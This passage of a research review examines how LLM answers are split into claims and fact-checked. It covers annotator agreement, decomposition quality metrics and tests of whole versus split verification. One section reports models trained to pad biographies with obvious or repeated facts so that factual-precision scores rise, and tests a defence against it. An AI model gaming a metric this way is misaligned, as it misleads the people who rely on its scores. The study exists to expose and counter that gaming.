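The published scores keep irrelevant facts in the denominator, so they count against a system just as unsupported facts do. This lowered PerplexityAI's score by about 14 points, partly because it often copied search results that were barely related to the person. Automated scoring can err in the opposite direction. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that common metrics give credit for any supported claim, relevant or not. When they filtered out irrelevant claims,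 precision fell by 4 to 15 points for every method that gave long answers.

Wang and colleagues built Factcheck-Bench from ChatGPT's answers to a wider range of questions. Ten annotators, from master's students to professors, worked in pairs through three stages. First they split each answer into claims, made each claim self-contained and marked which ones were worth checking. Next they judged whether the evidence supported each claim and corrected the false ones. Finally they merged the results into a revised answer. At each stage, partners worked alone, then discussed their differences and called in a third person if they couldn't agree.

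Of the 94 answers, 61 (65%) contained factual errors, but only 159 of the 661 check-worthy claims (24%) were false, with another 30 unsettled. A strict label for each answer would have rejected about two thirds of the answers, although over 70% of the claims were true. Evidence also tended to be harder to find for false claims. Annotators had to search for it by hand for nearly half of them, compared with about a quarter of the true ones.

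These percentages don't describe ChatGPT's typical answers, because Wang and colleagues deliberately looked for bad ones. Some were failures that users had posted on Twitter or that the team had thought up. The rest came from a public set of questions, and the team kept only answers for which an automatic scorer found support for fewer than one in five claims. Annotators found errors in only 24 of the 55 answers that passed this filter. The scorer was therefore far too harsh, which is a good reason to have people label at least some of the data.

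Newer models make fewer errors on the older prompts. In *FACTORY*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which could draw on retrieved passages. People checked 100 sentences per model on each of several prompt sets. They corrected automatically extracted claims and then searched online for evidence, which took about 12 minutes per sentence. Most models had a factual precision above 90% on an older prompt set but only around 60% on the hardest prompts in the new one. The researchers had chosen those prompts because Claude and GPT models did badly on them, so the 60% figure is a poor guide to everyday use. Even at 90% precision, between a third and two fifths of sentences with four or five facts would contain an error if errors were random, and somewhat fewer would if errors clustered as they did in the biographies.

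In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (October 2026), Niwa, Yamada and colleagues collected answers from eleven models to questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, such as whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. A language model split the 170 answers into 1,913 claims, and three professional annotators judged each one. Evidence supported 49% of the claims and refuted 13%. Another 29% remained unsettled, even though the annotators had about nine candidate pages per claim, and the remaining 9% couldn't be judged true or false at all.

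Of the claims that the evidence settled, 21% were false. A quarter of all claims answered the question directly, and according to the published counts, these were wrong about as often as the supplementary ones (22% in both cases). A reader therefore can't assume that the main answer is more likely to be correct than the details. A score that gives the share of supported claims doesn't show which kind of claim is wrong, because supplementary claims outnumber direct answers by more than two to one.

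### Whether people split a text in the same way

Factual precision depends on how a text is split, so it matters whether two careful people would split it the same way. Several studies report high agreement, but most didn't have people start from scratch.

In Factcheck-Bench, ChatGPT and the human annotators split 66 of the 277 check-worthy sentences (24%) into different numbers of claims. ChatGPT produced more claims in 48 of these and fewer in 18. For the other 211 sentences, the numbers matched and the wording was very close, with a word overlap of 0.88. However, the annotation tool showed people ChatGPT's split and let them edit it. Someone who finds a draft acceptable will leave it alone, even if they would have written something different from scratch, so the true difference is probably larger.

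Min and colleagues' annotators also started from a machine-generated draft. They merged facts in 34% of cases and split them further in 18%. In both studies, people more often thought the machine had split too finely than too coarsely.

*VISTA* (2025) measured agreement between annotators who edited the same automatically drafted claims from a dialogue. On average, about three quarters of the claims listed by either of two annotators were listed by both. *Structured Claim-Level Discourse Representations for Dense Health Narratives* (2026) reports 92% agreement on splitting people's accounts of their health.

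*Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025) reports less consistent results. Two people independently split three German administrative documents, following detailed guidelines that had been revised several times. Their agreement still varied widely, as did agreement between people and language models. Three documents is a tiny sample, and administrative rules are full of conditions that are hard to separate. But conditions are also where splitting most easily changes the meaning, so disagreement about them is worrying.

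Annotators still need to discuss how to split claims even when a stronger model drafts the splits. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), two annotators refined splits by Gemini-3-Pro, a much stronger model than those in the earlier studies. They spent 36 seconds per sentence on the splitting and another 48 reaching consensus.

ClaimDecomp's annotators had no draft, but both had read the same PolitiFact justification. On 50 claims that the researchers compared, 18% of one annotator's questions had no equivalent in the other's set. For the shorter list on each claim, the figure was 8.5%, so the lists differed mostly because one annotator had asked more questions. Chen and colleagues consider this high agreement, and it is, but the annotators were agreeing about what PolitiFact wrote. Two annotators who had seen only the claim might have diverged much more.

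### Whether people agree on the verdicts

Min and colleagues gave a tenth of their data to two annotators, who agreed on 96% of the labels for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI. About a fifth of the disagreements were mistakes, and the researchers attributed around 70% to facts that were still debatable after splitting. For example, two competent people can disagree about "Gerhard Fischer is an inventor," a claim that can hardly be split further. Fischer is widely known as the inventor of the metal detector, and the title of his Wikipedia article calls him an inventor, but Alexander Graham Bell had built a metal detector decades earlier.

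Agreement can be lower in other subjects. In *KnowMT-Bench* (2025), three annotators compared 1,687 atomic statements with long answers and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.62. FEVER's kappa for short, unsplit claims was slightly higher, at 0.68, but the two tasks differ too much for a strict comparison. Niwa and colleagues report 94% agreement between their final labels and those of two new annotators on 50 claims. However, they gave the new annotators the passage behind the original judgment, so the annotators did not have to find it themselves, which is often the hard part.

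Agreement also doesn't guarantee correct labels. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check statements in AI-written research reports on questions from their own fields. The researchers hid some statements whose correct labels they already knew among the rest, and the specialists got only 60.8% of these right. The researchers had altered about four in five of the hidden statements to make them false, so anyone who rejected everything would have scored around 80%. The specialists must therefore have accepted many of the false ones. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after three rounds of reviewing verdicts and reasons from increasingly capable AI checkers, though they were looking at the same claims again and repetition may have helped.

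Huang and colleagues chose to label whole sentences because imperfect splitting would have added noise. If any part of a sentence was contradicted or unsettled, the whole sentence took that label. This avoids splitting errors, but annotators must apply the all-must-hold rule mentally, often to several facts at once. *Averaging Bias*, which disputes that people's faithfulness labels reflect the parts of a text, counted about five sub-claims per sentence in two sets of summaries.

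The same team also re-examined Factcheck-Bench, where their automatic checker initially agreed with 82% of the labels. After people relabeled a sample of the disagreements without seeing the earlier verdicts, the checker's estimated accuracy rose to 93%. Many of its apparent errors had come from ambiguous claims or doubtful labels. Because the team rechecked only disagreements, the estimate could hardly go down, and mistakes shared by the checker and the original annotators went unnoticed. Still, a difference of a few points between two checkers on this dataset may be due more to the labels than to the checkers.

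Hand-labeled corpora like these can show how errors are distributed and give later experiments labels to score against, but not whether splitting claims helps an automatic checker. In most of them, people corrected the splits or worked from a finished fact-check, and they could discuss the hard cases. An automatic pipeline has to work with its own bad splits and missing evidence. To find out whether splitting still helps under those conditions, researchers have to give the same verifier the same claims both whole and in parts.

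## Measuring whether sub-claims say what the original said

A verifier can judge every sub-claim correctly and still get the original claim wrong if the decomposer has changed its meaning. Anyone comparing whole-claim with sub-claim verification therefore has to check the decomposition first. Mitra and colleagues built FactLens partly for this purpose. It grades a list of sub-claims on six measures, each with three possible scores.

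### Six measures and the mistakes behind them

A sub-claim is atomic if it asserts a single fact. The statement that the IOC was established in Paris on June 23, 1895, isn't atomic, because it gives both a place and a date. Only the year is wrong (it was 1894), but a reader who saw just the verdict "false" wouldn't know whether to correct the place or the date.

Sufficiency measures whether someone could check a sub-claim without seeing the original. For example, one source text says that Amanda Bauer attended the University of Cincinnati and that the school's nickname is Bearcats. If the decomposer writes only "The school's nickname is Bearcats", a reader can't tell which school it refers to. If the decomposer omits the nickname, the list scores lower on coverage, which measures whether the sub-claims include everything the original asserts.

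Fabrication covers anything the decomposer adds or changes, as in the earlier sales forecast, where a condition about growth became a plain assertion. The decomposer can also silently correct an error. Suppose the original calls Sydney the capital of Australia and the decomposer writes that Sydney is the capital of New South Wales. The new sub-claim is true, so the verifier accepts it and never checks the original error. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) describes the same problem with a person's birth date. A good decomposer has to copy mistakes faithfully, which may be hard for a language model that has learned the right answer.

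Mitra and colleagues treat the last two measures, redundancy and readability, as less important. Redundancy is repetition among the sub-claims, and it matters mainly under the share-supported rule, which counts them.

### How FactLens scores them automatically

In one version of the evaluator, GPT-4o-mini reads the claim and its sub-claims and scores each measure. In the other, the same model only lists the subjects and objects in each text, and fixed rules turn those lists into scores. A sub-claim with one subject and one object ("Kurt Cobain was a guitarist") is atomic and gets the highest score. One subject with several objects gets the middle score, and more than one subject gets the lowest. Coverage is high if every subject and object in the original appears in the sub-claims, and fabrication rises with the number of subjects and objects that weren't in the original. For redundancy,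 a program measures how similar the sub-claims are to each other.

Counting subjects and objects can't detect a lost relation. If a decomposer drops the "because" between Tokyo's population and Mount Fuji, both names remain, so coverage looks perfect. The fabrication count also wouldn't detect the change to the sales forecast, since turning a condition into an assertion adds no new subject or object.

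To test the evaluator, Mitra and colleagues prepared seven decompositions of each of ten claims. One was perfect, one came from a language model, and each of the other five had a deliberate fault in one of the measures other than readability. Two in-house annotators scored the decompositions using the same instructions as the model. The table shows how far the annotators agreed with each other, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and how well the two kinds of automatic score correlated with the annotators' scores. The last column comes from a separate, much larger set of claims.

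| Measure | Agreement between the two people | Correlation with people: language model | Correlation with people: counts or similarity | GPT-4o's average score (ideal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomicity | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 1.82 (3) |
| Sufficiency | 0.53 | 0.14 | none | 2.85 (3) |
| Fabrication | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 1.02 (1) |
| Coverage | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 2.89 (3) |
| Redundancy | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 1.15 (1) |
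| Readability | 0.96 | none | none | 2.95 (3) |

The final evaluator uses counts to score atomicity and coverage and the language model to score everything else. Its scores have a fair to moderate correlation with human scores except on sufficiency, where the correlation of 0.14 is not statistically distinguishable from zero and Krippendorff's alpha is only 0.05.

The test covers only 70 decompositions, so a correlation of 0.61 is compatible with a true value from about 0.44 to 0.74. The real uncertainty is larger because the 70 decompositions come from only ten claims. The researchers also used these results to choose between the two kinds of score, which makes the chosen ones look slightly better than they are. Most of the faults were introduced deliberately, and an evaluator that detects those may still miss the subtler errors that a good decomposer makes.

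### What FactLens found on 733 claims

The larger set has 733 complex claims from an existing benchmark. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 (405B) each split them into sub-claims. Both came close to the ideal on every measure except atomicity, where they averaged 1.82 and 1.87 out of 3. The sufficiency averages are of little use because that score matched people's judgments so poorly.

The low atomicity scores partly reflect a real failure to split claims, since both models often left one subject with several objects in the same sub-claim. But the rule also penalizes sub-claims that can't usefully be split. "Jeffry Denman has been called a natural scene stealer by The Houston Chronicle" got the lowest possible score, apparently because the newspaper counts as a second subject, though splitting the statement further would only lose who said it.

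Mitra and colleagues also tested whether atomicity, sufficiency, fabrication and coverage predict if the final verdict is right. They used logistic regression, a model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Fabrication had the largest weight, and more fabrication was associated with more wrong verdicts. This is plausible because a verifier can't correct for being given the wrong statement. But fabrication was so rare that the finding depends on very few cases. An average score of 1.01 or 1.02 is equivalent to about 7 to 15 of the 733 claims scoring one step too high.

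The regression predicted whether verdicts were right with an F1 of 0.71, which is hard to interpret without a baseline. If that is the ordinary F1 for "right", always predicting "right" would do at least as well whenever 55% or more of the verdicts were right.

### The same text gets different scores

The way a text is split also affects the scores that researchers publish. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) used Min and colleagues' method to score biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 language models. They varied only the splitting step, testing seven versions. Average factual precision ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%, and the finest splitter produced more than twice as many sub-claims as the coarsest.

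PredPatt accounts for most of that 11-point range. It extracts statements from a sentence's grammar, and a language model then tidies them up. The method turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil" and produced "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". The six methods that only prompt a language model all scored between 33.0% and 35.3%. They also ranked the 12 models in nearly the same order, with a few adjacent models swapping places, whereas GPT-4 fell from first to third under PredPatt.

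So the choice of prompt affects the ranking of models less than the headline range suggests, but it matters more when comparing scores across papers. GPT-4's score ranged from 51.1% to 56.1% across those six versions, so a five-point gap between two published scores may come entirely from how the claims were split.

Wanner and colleagues also had a language model check each sub-claim against the sentence it came from. The sentence supported 86% of PredPatt's sub-claims and 94% to 98% of those from the other versions. They recommend discarding unsupported sub-claims before verification, so that the writer isn't penalized for claims the decomposer added. This raised average scores by 2.5 to 4.2 points, but the differences between the six prompted versions' scores stayed as large as before. Part of the rise probably came from replies in which a model said it had no information about the person,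 which the decomposers had processed like any other text. With Min and colleagues' splitter, ChatGPT's score rose by nearly eight points, while the score of Alpaca 7B, a small open model, hardly changed.

Filtering out content that a decomposer added doesn't restore what it left out. To reward completeness, Wanner and colleagues rank decomposers by the average number of supported sub-claims per biography. Their own decomposer averaged 42.3, and the others averaged between 20.0 and 33.4. Theirs uses examples that they split by hand following Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, so that each sub-claim gives a property of one thing or a relation between two. Huang objects that a decomposer could rank high by repeating the same fact in different words. The ranking also penalized the decomposer with the most faithful sub-claims, placing it last because it made the fewest.

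### Leaving out what the text doesn't settle

Some sentences have no single correct decomposition because they have more than one meaning. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduces Claimify, a decomposer that extracts nothing from such a sentence unless the context settles the meaning. First, a language model removes opinions, advice and speculation. Next, it checks for ambiguity and judges whether readers would probably agree on one interpretation. Each of these steps runs three times, and a sentence must pass at least twice to continue. The model then writes the sub-claims, putting anything it inferred from context in square brackets.

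One sentence that Claimify dropped mentions the announcement of a winning project by Ryo Taniguchi on 28 February 2018. Taniguchi may have made the announcement or created the project. If a decomposer uses the wrong interpretation, the verifier checks a claim the writer never made. But dropping the sentence also leaves the date unchecked, even though it is the same under both interpretations. Dropping ambiguous sentences is reasonable for a chatbot's answer with dozens of other claims. It seems worse for a politician's statement, where the ambiguous sentence may be the one that matters and the politician could avoid being checked by being vague.

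Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three other decomposers on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4o throughout. They measured coverage in more detail than FactLens does. They broke each sentence into pieces of information, labeled each piece as checkable or not, and determined which pieces the sub-claims included.

| Decomposer | Sub-claims that follow from the text | Checkable information captured | Uncheckable information left out |
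|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

VeriScore best shows why faithfulness isn't enough. Nearly everything it extracted was faithful, but it missed 44% of what a checker could have verified, and any error in the missing part would never reach the verifier. DnD captured the most checkable information, but it also let through most of the opinions and advice, and about one in nine of its sub-claims didn't follow from the text. Claimify has the best balance, though it missed about an eighth of the checkable information.

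A language model also judged these results. It disagreed with the researchers on faithfulness in 5 of 80 sampled cases, or about 6%, so small differences in the first column don't mean much.

Metropolitansky and Larson also offer a reason sufficiency is so hard to score. "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but if Smith was talking about electric vehicles, a search might find that he opposes regulation of AI, and the verifier would reject a sub-claim that came from a true sentence. A sub-claim that says "the court" halted the Florida recount seems to lack context, yet a search would easily identify the US Supreme Court. They therefore add all the available context to a sub-claim and check whether the verdict changes. It changed for 11.5% to 13.5% of sub-claims, depending on the decomposer and search engine. Some of those changes may be noise, because a longer sub-claim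 brings up different pages.

They don't score atomicity at all, because splitting has no natural end point. A claim that California and New York banned plastic bags splits into two, but one could also extract "California exists". On this view, the low atomicity scores in FactLens may not be a serious fault.

### Faithful sub-claims can still inflate a score

"California exists" and the earlier "Biden is a human" would both be faithful sub-claims. Jiang and colleagues measured how much such statements can raise a score. They trained one version of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to write biographies from obvious facts and another to repeat easy facts. They then compared both with the original model, before and after applying Core, their method for removing duplicates and giving obvious facts little weight.

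| Biographies | Factual precision | With Core |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |

GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2% after the same training on obvious facts. With Core it scored 0.7%.

In another experiment, they falsified about half of the supported facts in normal biographies and then added obvious or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the clean ones, though this never happened with Core. Redundancy may be a minor measure in FactLens, but it can affect a score based on the share of supported sub-claims more than factual errors do.

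However, Core lowered the score of normal answers to medical questions from 83.4% to 71.3%, so scores with and without Core can't be compared. It also depends on other models to judge which sub-claims follow from which. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not stop every way of gaming the score.

### Near-perfect splitting of easy text

The most encouraging evidence on automatic splitting comes from a human check of its output. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, used Gemini-2.5-Flash to split model-written answers into sub-claims. Two of the researchers then checked 410 sub-claims from 15 answers, three each about people, chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. One sub-claim was unfaithful to its answer, another 13 made no sense without the surrounding text, and three claims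 from the answers were missing, for a total of 17 flaws, or about one per answer.

Fifteen answers is a small sample, and the researchers were checking their own system. They may also have overlooked some omissions, which are harder to notice than mistakes. Even so, unfaithful sub-claims must be rare for text like this, so the decomposer would be a minor source of error in the final score.

Weaker models do much worse. Huang tested three models on a mix of mostly short claims, many of them from Wikipedia, and had a specially trained model judge whether the original claim supported each sub-claim. The judge rated 95% of the sub-claims from Qwen3-32B as supported, compared with 80% from a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model and only 11% from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The judge was trained on examples that Qwen3-32B had split, so it may favor that model, but this can hardly explain an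 84-point lead over the Llama model.

How well sub-claims preserve the original meaning also depends on the text. For the science and geography questions, Bouchard and colleagues chose the subjects with the longest Wikipedia articles. An answer about a mountain is mostly a list of facts about one named thing, such as its height and location. A decomposer can split such a list almost anywhere without changing its meaning, as long as the mountain's name replaces each "it".

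Political claims depend more on comparisons, conditions and causes, which splitting tends to lose. Liu and colleagues, who studied a wider range of chatbot answers, judged about 13% of sub-claims incomplete, compared with the 3% that Bouchard and colleagues found unclear on their own. The two studies used different decomposers and standards, so the difference in text explains only part of that gap, and newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. But a mistake matters more in a short claim. The answers in the hand check had about 27 sub-claims each, so one bad sub-claim changes the share-supported score by less than four points. In a claim with three parts, losing one condition can reverse the verdict. Metropolitansky and Larson list political speeches among the kinds of text on which they haven't tested Claimify.

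All these checks compare the sub-claims with the wording of the original, so they can miss what it implies, and a better decomposer wouldn't fix that. In Chen and colleagues' example of the post about Nancy Pelosi's Tesla shares, a decomposer could get full marks for faithfulness and coverage without mentioning insider trading. If it did add a sub-claim about insider trading, FactLens would probably penalize it as a fabrication.

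## Controlled comparisons of whole-claim and part-by-part verdicts

Since 2023, researchers have run several tests that give one verifier the same claims whole and in parts, with conflicting results. Many of these tests use balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims the verifier accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects, so guessing scores 50%.

### Results in favor of splitting

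An early positive result came from Kamoi and colleagues (2023), who collected Wikipedia claims for the WiCE dataset and wrote a prompt, Claim-Split, to break them into sub-claims. According to Hu and colleagues, splitting helped the WiCE verifier, a pretrained natural language inference model, which judges whether one text follows from another. Kamoi and colleagues combined the sub-claim scores with the harmonic mean because a single verifier error can decide the verdict when only the lowest score counts.

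The gain did not appear with a better verifier. Hu and colleagues ran the same splitting prompt on WiCE with two other small models. Balanced accuracy rose from 54.8% to 56.3% with AlignScore but fell from 80.0% to 76.8% with a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck. The published precision and recall imply that MiniCheck accepted 81 of 111 supported claims when it checked them whole and 73 when it checked them in parts. With a finer splitter, based on the prompt of Min and colleagues, it accepted only 59, while its wrong acceptances fell from 32 with whole claims to 27. Splitting made MiniCheck stricter, as in the earlier probability example, but the finer splitter removed 22 correct acceptances and only five wrong ones.

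Mitra and colleagues compared the two methods on their 733 complex claims under the all-must-hold rule, using GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and supplying the correct evidence both times. The advantage of splitting grew with the number of sub-claims, but they show this in a chart and don't state the size of the gain. Part of the growth may come from the rule itself, which is stricter with longer claims. That strictness would help automatically if the longer claims in the set are more often false.

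Tran, Mai and Le report the largest gains in *CREDENCE* (2026). They split claims with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and verified them with a fine-tuned version of the same model. They tested this on five public datasets, reducing every label to "support" or "refute", and also tried Min and colleagues' splitting prompt.

| Dataset | Accuracy, whole | Split by CREDENCE | Split by the older prompt |
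|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| PubHealth | 68.8% | 69.9% | 68.6% |
| LIAR-PLUS | 51.1% | 67.0% | 58.3% |
| SciFact | 54.1% | 79.9% | 75.4% |
| CovidFact | 69.1% | 71.2% | 49.4% |

Nearly all of the average gain comes from LIAR-PLUS and SciFact, where the unsplit verifier was very weak. SciFact has 64 supported and 124 refuted claims, so always answering "refute" would score 66%, well above the verifier's 54% on whole claims. Tran and colleagues argue that strong evidence for some parts of a claim can hide the fact that another part is contradicted. But they count only 12% of SciFact claims, about 23 of the 188, as using a conjunction to join distinct assertions, while the gain is about 48 claims. Much of the gain probably has another source, perhaps that the pipeline answers "refute" more often.

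The aggregation rule is also unclear. In one passage, the whole claim takes the majority label of its sub-claims, and in another, a single refuted sub-claim refutes the whole claim. In the paper's example, the verifier supports two of three sub-claims and refutes the third. Under a majority vote, that claim would be supported, so the example is consistent only with the second rule.

With the same verifier, the older splitting prompt lowered accuracy on three of the five datasets. It lowered accuracy by nine points even on FEVER, where each claim states a single fact. Tran and colleagues found that on other datasets it sometimes dropped a number or turned "said they thought" into a plain statement of belief. A comparison like this tests only one splitter, and a different one can reverse the result.

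### Ten datasets and almost no change

In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) ran a much larger test on about 13,000 claims from ten datasets. Most were sentences from model-written summaries and answers, and each claim came with documents to check it against, so the test did not involve retrieval. They split the claims with the Claim-Split prompt, typically into two to four facts each, and applied the all-must-hold rule. They did not split the one dataset that already consisted of atomic facts.

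Huang later repeated the test with a small splitter trained on the DecMetrics measures, which reward complete, faithful and non-overlapping sub-claims. The table gives balanced accuracy for each verifier.

| Verifier | Whole | Split by Tang and colleagues | Split by Huang |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-CV | 62.1% | 58.8% | 55.5% |
| QAFactEval | 66.5% | 64.6% | 60.9% |
| SummaC-ZS | 67.9% | 69.1% | 67.3% |
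| AlignScore | 70.4% | 71.5% | 69.7% |
| MiniCheck-DBTA | 72.6% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| MiniCheck-RBTA | 72.7% | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 74.7% | 73.3% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | 75.6% | not tested |

Splitting claims raised GPT-4's score by 0.3 points, while some small models improved and others got worse. Since splitting multiplies the cost by two to four, Tang and colleagues advise against it until it clearly improves accuracy. They add that a pipeline may still need sub-claims to find the right evidence, and that splitting can show where the error is when a small verifier returns only a label.

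All seven small verifiers did worse with Huang's splitter, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. Huang calls the decrease slight and attributes it to the rule that every sub-claim must hold, which lets a claim fail over an inessential detail that is hard to verify. On a separate test set, the DecMetrics model had classified 99% of this splitter's sub-claims as faithful to the original, so high faithfulness scores evidently don't guarantee better verdicts.

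MiniCheck-FT5, the best of the small verifiers, lost accuracy with both splitters, possibly because it was trained to notice a single unsupported fact inside a longer sentence. To train it, Tang and colleagues generated documents that supported every fact in a claim, then removed a sentence so that one fact lost its support.

One of their examples shows why this is hard. A summary of an interview says that some airlines consider weather and labor problems beyond their control but that experts disagree. In the interview, the expert accepts the excuse about weather and rejects only the one about labor. The summary sentence contains four facts, and one of them is wrong. A verifier that can spot the error in the whole sentence has little to gain from a list of the four facts.

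### When the model can reason more than once

In *Think Right, Not More*, Chungkham and colleagues (2025) studied 2,495 real-world claims about quantities and dates, taken from the QuanTemp dataset and labelled true, false or conflicting. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, read three evidence snippets, either with or without a list of yes-or-no sub-questions about the claim. It then gave the overall verdict itself, so no fixed rule combined the answers.

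The model did this ten times for each claim. One version of the system took the most common verdict. The other, called best-of-N, used a second model to score the ten lines of reasoning and took the verdict from the highest-scoring one. The table shows F1 for each label and the macro-F1.

| Method | True | False | Conflicting | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common verdict, whole claim | 0.349 | 0.686 | 0.351 | 0.462 |
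| Most common verdict, with sub-questions | 0.375 | 0.693 | 0.323 | 0.464 |
| Best-of-N, whole claim | 0.442 | 0.753 | 0.403 | 0.532 |
| Best-of-N, with sub-questions | 0.438 | 0.763 | 0.352 | 0.518 |

Sub-questions made no real difference to the first version and lowered the second's macro-F1 by about 0.015. Choosing the best line of reasoning helped far more, raising macro-F1 by 0.07 for whole claims. Chungkham and colleagues found that some sub-questions led the model to side issues. They also argue that ten attempts already cover different aspects of a claim, so splitting it adds less. The system searched for evidence on the claim as a whole, so some sub-questions may also have had no relevant snippet.

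*Improving reasoning of Large Language Models for fact checking real-world complex claims* (Chungkham, 2025), an earlier master's thesis by the same lead author at Delft University of Technology, reached a more favorable conclusion on the same dataset. It found that splitting helped with conflicting claims but could hurt plainly true ones. One conflicting claim is that Barack Obama shut down the government for 16 days in 2013 to force through his health care law. The shutdown did last 16 days and was over that law, but the evidence indicates that a Republican-led Congress caused it by trying to defund the law. Sub-questions can separate the accurate part of the claim from the false attribution.

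Noisy evidence and overly specific sub-questions made the model too strict on true claims. Chungkham therefore proposes splitting only the claims that seem to need it.

In the later paper, by contrast, F1 for conflicting claims fell with sub-questions in both versions, by 0.03 and 0.05, while F1 for true claims rose in one and barely changed in the other. The results may differ because the thesis treats splitting and repeated reasoning as separate remedies, while the paper combines them. The idea that splitting suits conflicting claims still needs an independent test before anyone relies on it.

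### A comparison with matched prompts

Whole-claim and part-by-part checks often use very different prompts, so a difference in their results may come from the wording. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) uses prompts with the same inputs and a similar level of detail for both. The four models tested include Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the newest verifiers in any of these comparisons.

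In a single call, the model read a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labeled the candidate supported, partially supported or unsupported. One prompt instructed it to split the candidate into atomic claims and check each against the reference. Another gave it a rubric for judging the candidate as a whole. A third instructed it to split the reference instead and check whether the candidate covered each part.

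Zhang drew 200 questions from each of three question-answering datasets and gave each question two candidate answers. The first was an exact copy of the reference, which every method nearly always accepted, so the differences between methods come from the second. For TruthfulQA, the second candidate was a wrong answer, typically a common misconception. ASQA has ambiguous questions with several correct answers, and QAMPARI has questions whose answers are lists. For both of these datasets, the second candidate was missing about half of the content.

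| Model | TruthfulQA: whole / split | QAMPARI: whole / split | ASQA: whole / split | ASQA: reference split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 97.0% / 97.5% | 99.3% / 97.5% | 85.0% / 77.8% | 97.5% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 94.5% / 97.5% | 99.5% / 96.3% | 81.0% / 71.5% | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.8% / 97.8% | 99.8% / 92.8% | 72.0% / 56.5% | 93.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 93.0% / 96.3% | 99.3% / 95.3% | 69.8% / 55.0% | 86.8% |

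Splitting the candidate worked slightly better for catching misconceptions but much worse for finding omissions. With that prompt, GPT-4.1 correctly classified only 16% of the incomplete ASQA answers as partial. An incomplete answer can be correct in everything it states, so a list of its claims doesn't show what it leaves out. Splitting the reference produces a list of what the answer should include, which explains why it did so well on ASQA.

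The rubric for whole answers mentioned completeness and the main splitting prompt didn't, so the comparison was slightly uneven. On 50 ASQA candidates, Zhang tried a splitting prompt that did mention it. Opus 4.6 scored 78% with that prompt and 88% to 94% with three whole-answer prompts, so this difference in wording doesn't explain the gap.

The misconceptions are the more relevant test for checking whether a claim is true. Splitting gained 0.5 to 3.3 points on them, a statistically significant gain only for Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash Lite. A small relabeling also suggests that the ASQA result is mainly about completeness. Zhang labeled 60 candidates by hand and judged nine of the incomplete ASQA answers fully supported, because the information they gave was correct. One gave the date the 13th Amendment was ratified but left out its passage. With these labels, splitting the candidate got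 one or two more answers right than judging it whole for all three models tested. The margin is tiny and rests on one person's labels.

The model listed the claims, checked them and reached a verdict in one response, so the design doesn't test the usual pipeline, which checks each sub-claim separately and combines the results with a fixed rule. All three datasets are in English and come with a reference answer, which a fact-checker rarely has. Zhang also tested 100 answers written by language models, and judging them whole again matched the labels more often than judging them part by part. But a quarter of the supposedly shortened versions in that test still had all of their content, so the result is weak evidence either way.

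### Bad splits explain some of the losses

Hu and colleagues give the fullest explanation of why these results differ. They sorted the decomposition errors behind wrong verdicts into four kinds.

One decomposition error is omission. A decomposer reduced the claim that other countries had proved US regulators wrong about hydroxychloroquine to "Other countries have proved something", which gives a verifier almost nothing to reject. Another error is ambiguity, as in a sub-claim that "the bacterium" was discovered in 1882, which doesn't identify the bacterium. Over-decomposition produces sub-claims that nobody needs to check, such as "I am an AI language model".

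The fourth error is a change of meaning, which includes the silent corrections described earlier. One false claim was that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The decomposer turned it into four true sub-claims that they had not.

Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o look for these errors in the output of two splitters. In a sample of 100 decompositions, GPT-4o's judgments agreed with human ones 83% of the time. Min and colleagues' prompt, which aims for the smallest possible facts, over-split far more often. VeriScore, which extracts only verifiable statements, tended to leave out context.

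They then had a model use the same error descriptions to rewrite the faulty splits. The table shows balanced accuracy with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. FELM and BingChat contain chatbot answers, and ClaimDecomp contains the PolitiFact claims described earlier.

| Dataset | Whole | Fine split | Fine split, repaired | VeriScore split | VeriScore split, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FELM | 65.3% | 57.9% | 67.0% | 67.3% | 68.3% |
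| BingChat | 54.6% | 49.9% | 56.7% | 54.2% | 55.2% |
| ClaimDecomp | 58.4% | 58.1% | 58.6% | 59.4% | 59.9% |

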